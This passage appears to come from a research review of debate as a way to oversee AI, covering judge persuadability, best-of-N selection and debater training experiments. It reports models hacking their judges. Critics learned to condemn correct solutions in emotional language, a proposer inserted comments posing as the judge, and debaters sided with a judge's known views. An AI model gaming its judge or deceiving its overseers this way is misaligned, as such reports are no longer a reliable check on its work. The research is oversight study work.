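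The persuasion techniques added nothing on average. Three language models rated how rhetorical each of the 41 techniques sounded, and these ratings did not correlate with the drop in rejections of wrong answers. Explanations with no specific content made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations taken from other questions made them much stricter, so the judges were apparently responding to specific support for the answer they were judging. This makes the effect harder to classify as a response to a peripheral cue, because the explanation is about the question, even though it may not match the image.

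Knowing the answer partly protected judges from persuasive explanations. On a separate set of easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own, they rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers without an explanation and 77% with a persuasive one. The open models in the main test had a rejection rate for wrong answers about 20 percentage points lower when they saw an explanation, but two of the six proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more. On another dataset, though, Luna became more lenient towards wrong answers when it saw an explanation.

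No opponent replied in these experiments, so they are closer to consultancy than to debate, where equal boosts to both sides would cancel out.

### Disputes without an agreed answer

Experimenters can check all of these verdicts against a label for the right or better answer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) uses questions with no such label. They come from 15 appeals in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge dissented. Four models acted as advocates, writing arguments for both sides of each case, and 20 model set-ups judged between pairs of these advocates.

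The experimenters assigned advocates to sides at random, so a judge that decided only on the merits would let each advocate win half the time. Suttle and Lillis define a judge's *persuadability* for two advocates as

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the advocates' wins in n trials. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, persuadability is 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 70% of cases. Between the strongest and the weakest advocate, the stronger won 63% to 91%, depending on the judge.

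Chance inflates this measure because the formula ignores which advocate is ahead. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that chose at random would score about 0.04. Suttle and Lillis's significance tests rule out pure chance for every judge, but the lowest scores are only about twice the score from random choice.

A judge can also get a low score for two very different reasons. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning both scored around 0.1. When the experimenters reversed the order of the parties, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced Gemini 3 Pro in later tests, changed 11% of its verdicts, while GPT-5 nano changed 58%. When they presented only an argument against the judge's original verdict, Gemini changed between 7% and 11% of its verdicts and GPT-5 nano changed 82%. Gemini seems to have held to its own view of the cases. GPT-5 nano apparently couldn't tell which of two opposing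 arguments was stronger, so being the better advocate made little difference.

One-sided persuasion also depended on how the argument was presented. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11% of its verdicts when it read only an argument for the other side, but 55% when the conversation also contained its earlier verdict and the argument came as a user's reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the user. A debate largely avoids the problem because the judge reads two opposing positions and can't agree with both.

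It is hard to establish whether the winning advocates had better arguments. Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case and matched it against a copy of itself without the summary. The advocate with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, which suggests that legal content played a part, but only one of the differences was statistically significant on its own. They also asked two law graduates to choose the more persuasive argument in 180 pairs. The graduates agreed on only 100, compared with the 90 expected by chance. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The model judges ranked GPT-4o lowest, but neither graduate did.

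When a judge sides with the better advocate on such questions, it may be recognising a better legal argument or responding to a better performance. The experiment can't show which happened in a given case, and human experts disagree too much to provide a standard. Developers would face the same difficulty if they trained debaters on research plans or value judgments.

### Whether training would find these weaknesses

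In all of these tests, the experimenter chose the cue and put it in the prompt. The tests show that a judge has a weakness, but not that a debater would learn to exploit it, because training can only reward behavior that the debater produces. A debater can't normally write the labels in the judge's prompt. It can claim expertise in its own speech, but the judge may treat that claim differently from a statement by the experimenter. An opponent may also expose a trick that would work if no one pointed it out, and a word limit may leave no room for the trick.

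Passing these tests also provides only limited reassurance. A benchmark covers a dozen or so known cues, while training samples thousands of speeches and reinforces whatever earns more votes, including combinations of content and style that no researcher has named. To learn which weaknesses matter, researchers have to train debaters to win the judge's verdict and see what they learn.

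## Selecting the most persuasive arguments without retraining the model

Training a debater takes a lot of compute, and a run can fail because of a badly chosen setting unrelated to debate. Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N outputs, is a way to find out what a judge's verdicts reward with less compute. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind such methods, notes that best-of-N sampling needs no extra training and works with almost any model. But a larger N makes it easier to find outputs that exploit the judge's errors.

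### What selection can imitate

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this danger to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the judge often overrates the answer that scores highest among many.

Suppose a judge ranks every answer a model might give. In the bottom half of the ranking, 40% of the answers are right. From there up to the 98th percentile, 70% are right. The top 2% are all wrong answers that fool the judge. A single answer drawn at random is right 54% of the time. If the model draws four answers and the judge's highest-ranked one is selected, it is right 63% of the time, because selection mostly avoids the bottom half. Accuracy falls to 57% with ten draws and 25% with fifty, because fifty draws usually include at least one of the answers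 that fool the judge. The judge's average score for the selected answer keeps rising as the number of draws increases.

Khalaf and colleagues call the point where true quality starts to fall the *hacking threshold*. Quality can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. An experiment that stops at the best of four can't show whether quality would have fallen with more candidates.

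Best-of-N selection on one question also has no effect on the next. Suppose a certain sentence wins any debate, but the model writes it in only one of every 10,000 speeches. It will appear in about one in 1,000 sets of ten speeches. Training would make the model more likely to use the sentence everywhere. Arcadia Alignment therefore treats success under best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for a debate protocol to work in training. The group expects the relation between win rate and accuracy to carry over to training better than the size of the gains, because earlier work on reward models found similar curves for both methods, with reinforcement learning going further along them. It adds that the comparison is less straightforward with two players.

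### Debates about hidden stories

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (February 2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested whether selecting for persuasion helps a judge find the truth. Their debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for two different answers to a hard comprehension question. As in the later debates of Arnesen and colleagues, the judge couldn't see the story, but genuine quotations were marked. The researchers told the judge to trust only the marked quotations.

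Each debate had three rounds. Khan and colleagues limited speeches to 150 words because GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, had favoured longer arguments in early tests even when they were worse. They generated up to 32 arguments at a time and had a model that couldn't see the story pick the most persuasive one. Sometimes they also had a model criticise and revise an argument, which helped less than generating more arguments to choose from. They made 20 debaters by combining four language models with various amounts of selection and revision.

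They measured persuasiveness with *Elo ratings*, which come from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A rating lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of debates, and a lead of 400 points to winning 91%. Each debater received one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. The difference between the two ratings shows how much defending the correct answer helped the debater.

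Arguing for the correct answer helped every debater, and it helped the more persuasive ones more. When copies of the same debater argued against each other, judges were more accurate when the debater was more persuasive. With GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge and the best of 16 arguments, the judge was right 76% of the time in debate, compared with 54% in consultancy and 48% with no help. Human judges also did better with debate than with consultancy.

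More persuasive consultants, however, made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending correct answers but poor at defending incorrect ones, so selection had more room to improve their arguments for incorrect answers.

Part of this contrast is arithmetic. The consultants had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Let A be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and F the share of wrong ones. The consultant's win rate is ω = (A + F)/2 and the judge's accuracy is (A + 1 − F)/2. Since A can't exceed 1, accuracy can't exceed

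3/2 − ω.

A consultant who wins 80% of the time therefore limits the judge to 70% accuracy, and one who always wins leaves the judge at 50%. A debate between equally skilled debaters has no such ceiling, because one side always wins and the other loses. But the ceiling alone doesn't explain why selection improved consultants more when they were defending wrong answers.

The speeches give some idea of what selection favoured. Within each model family, stronger debaters used more verified quotations. Across all the debaters, the stronger ones also preferred longer, genuine passages and invented or repeated quotations less often. When Khan and colleagues ran debates with only quotations, only arguments, or both, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. The debaters' own prose therefore gave the wrong side an advantage, which the quotations limited.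 Khan and colleagues note that without verified evidence, a debater could make up a story in which its answer is correct.

### Selecting a strategy for every question

Selection can look for general tricks by choosing among instructions instead of speeches. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) started with 35 short debating instructions in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. The rationality instructions told the debater to use statistics or logical deduction, for example, and the deception instructions told it to lie or invent data. The instructions competed in debates about hidden stories. In each generation, the researchers dropped the worse half of the instructions in six of the families, and a language model wrote variations on the better half. In the seventh family, which contained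 deliberately inept instructions, they dropped the better half instead.

In a run with a small model and 100 questions, the rationality family led for most of the 20 generations, but the deception family overtook it in the last two. If the experiment had stopped a few generations earlier, it would have found that the judge rewarded rationality most. The family names describe the starting instructions, so they don't show how much lying the winning speeches contained.

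In another run, an instruction's Elo rating correlated strongly with the judge's accuracy on new questions (r = 0.892). That run used only ten questions, and the correlation covers all the families of instructions. The inept instructions would lose debates and inform the judge badly, so including them widens the range of ratings and accuracy and raises the correlation. The correlation therefore provides little evidence about whether the best deceptive instructions served the judge as well as the best rational ones.

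Reedi and colleagues mainly asked whether instructions selected for persuasion work as well on new questions as instructions selected for making the judge accurate. The instructions selected for persuasion usually had a smaller drop in performance from old questions to new ones, with a difference of up to 14 percentage points. Even so, Reedi and colleagues advise against using persuasion as the only objective, because it can reward deception.

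### Tasks without hidden text

A judge who can't see the story depends on the debaters for nearly every fact. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (July 2024), tested whether debate also helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters but less ability. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three hid an article from the judge. The other six hid nothing and covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

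Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all the tasks, but not always more accurate than when they answered alone. With a hidden article, all but the weakest judge did better with debate than alone. On the text tasks without one, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate (p = 0.037) and Gemini Pro 1.0 did not gain reliably. Gemini Pro 1.5, which was as capable as the debaters, did worse after reading a debate than when it answered the question directly.

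Choosing the best of four speeches raised the debaters' Elo rating but did not significantly raise the judge's accuracy. Every debater still did better when arguing for the correct answer, but on the tasks without a hidden article, this advantage did not clearly grow as debaters became more persuasive. A smaller experiment on grade-school mathematics, with seven debater models and four judges, also found no positive relation between persuasiveness and accuracy.

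Kenton and colleagues call the best-of-four result a mildly negative sign for training. However, their selection was weaker than that of Khan and colleagues, because they chose among fewer speeches and had the debater model choose instead of a model in the judge's position. They also note that the earlier study did not directly report how N affected accuracy. The choice of language model was the strongest predictor of persuasiveness in that study, so part of the trend may show only that better models debate better.

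Debate's advantage was clearest when a model could choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, judges found the model about equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so a reward based on their verdicts could reinforce mistakes the model already makes. In debate, judges rejected wrong choices much more often than in consultancy, though they also rejected more right ones.

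### Arguing for what the model believes

Debaters may do better when arguing for correct answers because there are better arguments for those answers, or because the models believe them and argue more effectively for what they believe. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of belief by choosing questions with no agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas. They asked four models 300 of these questions several times, in different wordings, and kept the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers. They treated those answers as the models' beliefs, though they acknowledge that this is a weak measure.

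With Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge, all four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own view. Carro and colleagues then gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same model, one for its view and one against it, without revealing which was which. GPT-5-chat usually preferred the argument against the model's own view, rating it clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opposing side more.

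Carro and colleagues suggest that this might resemble human lying, which takes effort and can produce longer, more elaborate stories, but they doubt the comparison applies to language models. The judge's own opinions offer a simpler explanation. In debates where both sides spoke at once, the judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, regardless of who was arguing. Language models often have similar views, so a debater defending its own view was probably often defending the judge's too, and could then win more often despite making worse arguments.

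If so, the result gives only limited support to the idea that honesty is more persuasive. The quality ratings aren't decisive either, since they come from another language model, which may respond to an aggressive tone or the appearance of evidence. The study also can't show whether verdicts were correct, because the questions have no agreed answers.

The debaters also tried to exploit the judge's opinions. When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's view, the model often chose to defend the judge's side. It rarely changed sides without such a description. So letting a proposer choose its own answer means it doesn't have to defend things it doesn't believe, but also lets it choose the answer the judge already favours.

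### Selecting solutions and critiques together

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment tested a form of selection closer to training. Its proposer wrote solutions to open-ended questions, and the group measured how often the selected solutions were correct. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems; ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about inferring rules that transform coloured grids; and miniF2F, a set of mathematical theorems to prove in the proof checker Lean. The group chose questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly between 5% and 60% of the time, which left room for improvement.

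Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions, critiques and rebuttals, with its private reasoning turned off to save money. In the main experiment, the judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model. It had to answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the solution was correct. The score was the probability it gave to "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

For each question, the group generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took over 50,000 calls to the debater model and cost about $500. With only a proposer and a critic, selection works from the inside outwards:

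1. For each solution, rank the critiques by how low they push the judge's score.
2. Calculate how likely each critique is to be the most damaging of m random draws, and use these probabilities to average the judge's scores. The result is the solution's value.
3. Rank the solutions by value, and calculate how likely each is to be the best of n random draws.
4. Add up these probabilities for the correct solutions. The sum is the proposer's accuracy.

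The numbers m and n set the pressure on the critic and the proposer separately. Here is an invented example with two solutions and three critiques of each:

| Solution | Score without critique | Scores after each critique | Plain average (m = 1) | Average for m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.90 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Right | 0.80 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Without a critic, the wrong solution scores higher than the right one. An ordinary critic reverses this order because one of the critiques identifies a serious flaw in the wrong solution. Applying optimisation pressure to the critic widens the right solution's lead from 0.07 to 0.18. This does not change how often best-of-n selects the right solution, because best-of-n uses only the order of the solutions.

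The real results followed much the same pattern. When the group selected solutions on the judge's score alone, accuracy on the ARC puzzles rose by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, the proposer's win rate rose and its accuracy fell, which is judge hacking. There were also signs of this on the Lean proofs. Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy on both of these tasks. Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques made no measurable difference on any of the three tasks.

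This null result is not conclusive. Stronger selection relies on fewer critiques, so the estimates become noisier and could hide a small benefit. The group also suspects that the proposer wasn't under enough pressure to need a better critic. Training may also produce a different result, because many training methods use the size of rewards as well as their order.

Even the critic under no selection pressure had an advantage that training might not give it, because each solution's value was averaged over 50 critiques. In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers separated the two effects and found that averaging had a large effect, while choosing damaging critiques had little except on programming problems with a rebuttal. A training run that generates only one critique per solution would get a noisier signal and might benefit less.

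#### What a winning critique looked like

On five of the ten programming problems, selecting better critiques improved accuracy. Arcadia Alignment attributes this to critics that computed a counterexample. On one problem, even the strongest critic couldn't find a counterexample, and selecting critiques reduced accuracy.

In one of the printed examples, the stronger critique persuaded the judge despite containing an error. The problem involves a star with N arms, each M points long. Someone starts at the centre and keeps moving to a random neighbouring point, and the program has to calculate the average number of steps needed to visit every point. The proposed formula, N·M·(N·M + N − 1), is wrong. In the weaker critique, the critic tried several small stars, found that the formula seemed to work for each, and still insisted that it must fail somewhere. The judge gave the solution a score of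 0.59. In the stronger critique, the critic tried two arms of length one, for which the formula gives 6, and said the correct answer is 4. The correct answer is 5, but the judge's score still fell to 0.

The formula does fail in this case, but the correct answer is 5. The first step reaches one end and the second returns to the centre. From there, the average number of further steps x satisfies

x = ½ × 1 + ½ × (2 + x),

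so x = 3. The weak critique had tried the same star and calculated 6, which matched the formula. Both critics therefore got the sum wrong, and the judge was persuaded by the one whose mistake produced a contradiction. Its verdict was right, but the same kind of mistake could sink a correct formula.

#### Rebuttals and longer reasoning

Letting the proposer answer the critic raised accuracy on the programming problems and ARC puzzles. On the Lean proofs, it lowered accuracy but raised the win rate, which suggests that the proposer was persuading the judge to dismiss valid objections. The proposer had instructions never to concede, and the judge couldn't run the proof checker.

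Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate improved on consultancy in code, logic and mathematics only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. In an earlier version of the post, they reported that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message and that removing the rebuttals made almost no difference. They caution that rebuttals might still be useful in training.

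More debate means more text, so Arcadia Alignment also tested replacing debate with a comparable amount of extra reasoning by the proposer. Debate still did better on the programming problems and ARC puzzles, but extra reasoning did better on the Lean proofs. Letting the judge reason before its verdict raised accuracy on the programming problems when there was no critic, but otherwise changed little on them. The main trends also held for other judges and for 30 questions drawn more randomly. The experiments covered only a small set of tasks with checkable answers, and the group did not test how much the results depend on the debaters' instructions.

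### Graded pressure on an image judge

Another experiment from 2026 used the pixel game from the original debate proposal to compare debate with consultancy at many levels of pressure. The experimenters divided each image into 36 cells, and the judge, a small image classifier, could see only four. In consultancy, one agent made a claim about what the image showed and revealed four cells to support it. In debate, that agent took turns revealing cells with an opponent, which chose cells to make the judge doubt the claim.

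The agents ranked their possible moves by how well each would work on the judge, then picked at random from the top k. With k = 1, they always made the best move, and as k grew, their choices became more random. When every choice of cells was random, the agent named whatever the judge would favour on average over all 58,905 possible views of four cells. This is equivalent to polling an *ensemble*, a group of judges that are each shown a different part of the image.

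The judge had learned from randomly chosen cells and then stayed fixed. As pressure on the consultant rose, its claims became less accurate on all six sets of images, by 3 to 23 percentage points, while accuracy under debate stayed roughly flat. At full pressure, debate was 5 to 23 points more accurate than consultancy.

But debate never beat the ensemble by more than 3 points at any level of pressure. The opponent mostly seems to have kept the first agent away from the rare combinations of cells that fool the judge. It helped very little in finding answers that random evidence would have missed. This result gives no sign that debate can reach beyond the judge's own ability, as Irving and colleagues hoped it would.

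When the experimenters then let the judge learn from the cells that the agents actually chose, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. On handwritten digits, when the judge could see the agent's claim, the claim was right 94.4% of the time in consultancy, 93.4% to 94.1% in two-turn debates, and about 88% to 89% in four-turn debates. The judge had learned mostly to believe the agent but to penalise it when the visible cells showed it was lying, which was enough to keep the consultant fairly honest without an opponent.

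Random evidence may work especially well for images, because four random cells often reveal something about a digit, while four random lines from a novel will rarely answer a question about its plot. The agents also couldn't explain anything, so the game leaves out any help a weak judge might get from following a stronger model's reasoning. Judges can learn this way only if someone supplies the correct answers during their training. Nobody can do that for research plans or value judgments, so agents can still exploit the judge's remaining mistakes, and an opponent that only limits this exploitation is more useful than it was in the game with trained judges.

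## Training debaters against a language-model judge

A few groups have trained debaters on a judge's verdicts rather than relying on selection alone. Their results range from a judge that became more accurate as the debaters improved to one that rejected more and more correct solutions.

### Debaters who can read what the judge can't

Ansh Radhakrishnan described the earliest of these experiments, run at Anthropic, in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Two copies of a model based on Claude 2 read a passage and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge, also based on Claude 2, saw only their arguments, with genuine quotations marked. In Anthropic's earlier attempts, debaters had failed to engage with their opponents and had lost coherence over several rounds, so each now gave a single speech without seeing the other's. The main part of each debater's reward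 was the logarithm of the odds the judge gave its answer. If the judge put 80% on one answer, its defender received ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, and the other debater received −1.4.

Later versions of the debater beat earlier ones. Radhakrishnan also read about 30 debates without knowing which version had produced them, and thought the debaters were learning to find better evidence. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. But Radhakrishnan was also training the judge on the correct answers during those steps. For any one version of the judge, stronger debaters had no clear effect on accuracy, so most of the gain probably came from training the judge. The judge seems to have learned how to read debates, since a second judge trained on the same questions without any arguments stayed at about 67%.

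In September 2024, Arnesen and colleagues returned to debates about stories hidden from the judge, and kept the judge fixed while they trained the debater. The debater was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo, a more capable model whose only disadvantage was not having the story. Before they fine-tuned it on human verdicts, the judge sided with consultants 72% of the time, although half of the consultants were defending wrong answers. The debater first learned from transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then went through two rounds of training on pairs of its own speeches, with 7,512 new pairs in each round.

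The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on a test set of 433 questions. Consultants also became more persuasive. The judge accepted 36% of their answers at the start of training and about half at the end, but its accuracy did not improve. The ceiling on accuracy in consultancy, 3/2 − ω, where ω is the consultant's win rate, can't explain this, because it is still 100% when the consultant wins half the time.

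Training also changed how much the speakers quoted from the story. Debaters ended up using 96% more quoted words, while consultants used 70% fewer, though the consultants' results varied so much that this drop was barely significant. In the consultants' second speech, 98% of what they quoted repeated the first. Since the judge can't see the story, each new genuine quotation gives it more information. In the 2023 experiment, the amount of quotation stayed about the same during training, which may be one reason stronger debaters did not help that judge.

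What the debaters learned also worked on a judge that wasn't used in their training. Across the saved versions, win rates under the trained judge and under an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. Arnesen and colleagues take this as a sign that the consultants had learned quirks of their own judge. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the debaters' win rates covered a wider range, which tends to raise a correlation.

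In the original case for debate, the judge gets to the truth because one debater refutes the other's lies. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign of this. They compared debate with three forms of consultancy, averaging over all the saved versions:

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, who may be on either side | 68% |
| A consultant for each side, in separate sessions with averaged verdicts | 72% |
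| A consultant for each side, in the same session | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between the first row and the last come from hearing both sides and being able to compare them. At most two come from replies, and even those might reflect the debaters' different training. Debates with one speech each, which allowed no replies, led to verdicts as accurate as debates with two speeches each. So the judge gained mainly from seeing more of the evidence, which gives less reason to hope that debate will help on tasks where the judge already has all the evidence.

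### A critic that may only attack

Both experiments assigned the answers in advance, so training could change how the models argued but not which answer they defended. In 2026, another group of researchers trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, on competition mathematics and let the proposer choose its own answer. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. In the short version of the debate, the critic attacked the solution and the judge decided. In the long version, the proposer replied to the critic, and the critic then gave a closing speech.

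The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, it ended up higher with a critic than without one, though not as high as when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. But the judge's accuracy fell steeply after the first 50 training steps of the long version, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

Transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language, repeatedly claiming that it was incomplete or fell short of a proof. In the long version, the critic opened by agreeing that the solution looked right, then attacked it in the closing speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

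The proposer could still improve because it learns only from differences in reward. For each problem, this training method compares each of eight proposals' rewards with their average. Suppose the judge accepts correct proposals 90% of the time and wrong ones 50% of the time. If a harsher critic cuts both rates by 40 points, the average reward falls, but the gap between correct and wrong proposals stays the same, so the proposer's training doesn't change.

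When the researchers replaced the weak judge with a copy of the debater model, the critic developed the same habit, but more slowly and less severely. The critic also no longer gave the proposer a visible advantage. The judge could classify almost every solution correctly at the start of training, so a critic could add little.

The researchers treat the results as an illustration. They ran each setting once and had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the version without a critic. Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen3-30B had largely mastered this set of problems before training began, and they think this is why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (several hundred words). If so, part of the improvement may have come from the proposer learning to fit its solutions within that limit.

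### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton and colleagues published their own results in August 2026. They trained a debater of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The debater started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was the weaker model for most of the training.

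| Source of the reward | Peak proposer accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 2.1 points, about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's unaided verdicts and training on the truth. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they concede that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

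They attach more importance to what happened after the peak. Without a critic, accuracy fell as training went on, while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak, and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth held steady for much longer. On a task without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training. A method that stays near its peak is therefore more useful to them than two extra points.

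Some of the stability in this comparison may have nothing to do with the critic, however. To keep training with two players stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, to a quarter of its usual value. Only about half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. Slower learning would by itself postpone judge hacking, and the paper describes no run without a critic at the lower rate. But slower learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a run that was merely slow should have kept changing. When the researchers matched proposers and critics from neighbouring stages of training, later proposers did better against the same critic only until about 40% of the way through, and later critics stopped improving even sooner.

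#### What the proposer learned without a critic

Without a critic, the model learned to write in an authoritative tone, skip steps and declare problems flawed. It also began to insert comments posing as the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them at 60%.

The judge's written analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over the same training. The judge copied the proposer's steps and accepted claims without justification. Its weights had not changed, so the difference must come from the solutions it was reading. In terms of the earlier model, the proposer had apparently found text that lowers w, the judge's sensitivity to quality. The verdicts also became less accurate, which suggests the analyses were worse, not just shorter.

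Judge hacking can also be much harder to see. Zhou trained a small Qwen3 model on grade-school mathematics with no opponent, rewarding it with its own verdicts on its answers. Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou then repeated the training with the same data and method but rewarded correct answers instead. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed, so the verdict-based reward had caused the gap to widen.

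A developer who searched transcripts for bluster or fake verdicts would have caught Kenton and colleagues' proposer but missed Zhou's, whose wrong answers looked tidy.

#### What the critic learned

When training included a critic, the proposer no longer impersonated the judge late in the run, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. Most of the hacking now came from the critic.

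The critic had two main strategies. One was to point out steps that the proposer really had skipped or failed to justify, which persuaded the judge. The other was to quibble about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. This occasionally won some of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. Even a real gap in the proposer's reasoning is only weak evidence that the judge should rule against it, because the judge had to rule on the final answer, and a solution with a missing step can still reach the right one.

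In most runs, the instructions called the critic an "honest broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. But the critic received no reward for persuading the judge to accept a solution. It often conceded early in training and rarely did by the end. A different prompt, which told it to make the strongest case against the solution, led to the same behaviour.

In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues describe the critiques less charitably than in the paper. They say that the bold type, capitals and demands that the judge reject the solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw" look like judge hacking. They argue, however, that the critic's honesty mostly doesn't matter, because developers would keep only the model's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The critic can therefore argue as hard as possible whatever the merits, as a lawyer might, provided that the proposer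 learns to give correct answers.

The accuracy figures give this limited support. But the proposer and the critic share weights, so every reward for a successful bluff also trains the model that developers mean to keep. According to the same post, the main reason for using debate is to prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which a model rewarded for small deceptions becomes less trustworthy in general. Kenton and colleagues did not test whether what the critic learned spreads in this way, and they leave the connection between debate training and traits such as deception to future work. Separate weights for the two roles would reduce the risk but double the memory needed for the models.

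#### Word limits

All of these results depend on a limit on the critic's length. In the early runs without one, critiques grew longer and won almost every time, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias towards long texts. If the longer critiques had won because they contained more valid objections, the judge should have been better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the proposer should have kept learning.

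They then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and proposer accuracy peaked at about the same level with each. At 150 words the critic was noticeably more aggressive and sometimes dominated, though the proposer's accuracy did not fall. The limit applied only to what the judge could see, and the critic's private reasoning had no length limit.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They also consider the word limit a crude solution. It stops the critic from overwhelming the judge with text, but also from explaining a subtle error that takes 400 words to set out. As models improve, the remaining errors in their solutions are likely to be of this kind.

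#### Changes that did not help

An alternative to using a critic is to show the judge two solutions to the same problem and reward the one it prefers, since a correct solution might make the faults of a wrong one easier to see. But the model hacked the judge faster than before, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. Comparing solutions removes the effect of a cue when both have it equally, but when one has more of it, that solution still has an advantage.

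Kenton and colleagues also told the proposer to write in short, numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. With this format, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. They suspect the format took effort away from the mathematics.

Training on debates in which the judge could declare a draw did no better than training without a critic. The same was true when the critic was a separate, fixed model, so Kenton and colleagues consider it essential to train the critic along with the proposer. *RLAC* (2025) also found trained critics more effective than fixed ones, in factual writing and in code. In that method, however, the critic must name a specific fault, and an external validator checks whether the fault is real, so the critic gets no reward for emphatic language.

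These findings seem to conflict with those of Arcadia Alignment, who found no measurable gain from selecting more damaging critiques. The difference may be that a proposer trained against a fixed critic can learn what that critic misses, whereas a proposer under best-of-N sampling can't because its weights never change. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly.

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it complied, sometimes clumsily mentioning the instruction in its solution. Training then overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the usual level, with or without a critic. The researchers suggest that solving the problem was the easier way to win. So the judge's verdicts reward correct answers early in training, and hacking takes over later, when further progress in mathematics is harder.

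Tricks that fool the judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained on the correct answers, the reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones, which suggests that some of what the model learned applied only to problems it had seen. This gap was much smaller when the reward came from the judge, and cutting the training data to a fifth widened it less. They attribute this to the judge having the same weakness on every problem, while each problem needs somewhat different mathematics. If they are right, a model could learn a trick from a small number of problems on which the judge is easy to fool, then use it everywhere.

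### Prover-estimator debate with small models

Guan and Hou were the first to train models with prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to handle flaws nobody can locate. They used questions about stories from QuALITY, which both Radhakrishnan and Arnesen and colleagues had also used. The prover and the estimator were separate copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. At the end of each debate, a much stronger model checked the prover's last subclaim several times and ruled by majority.

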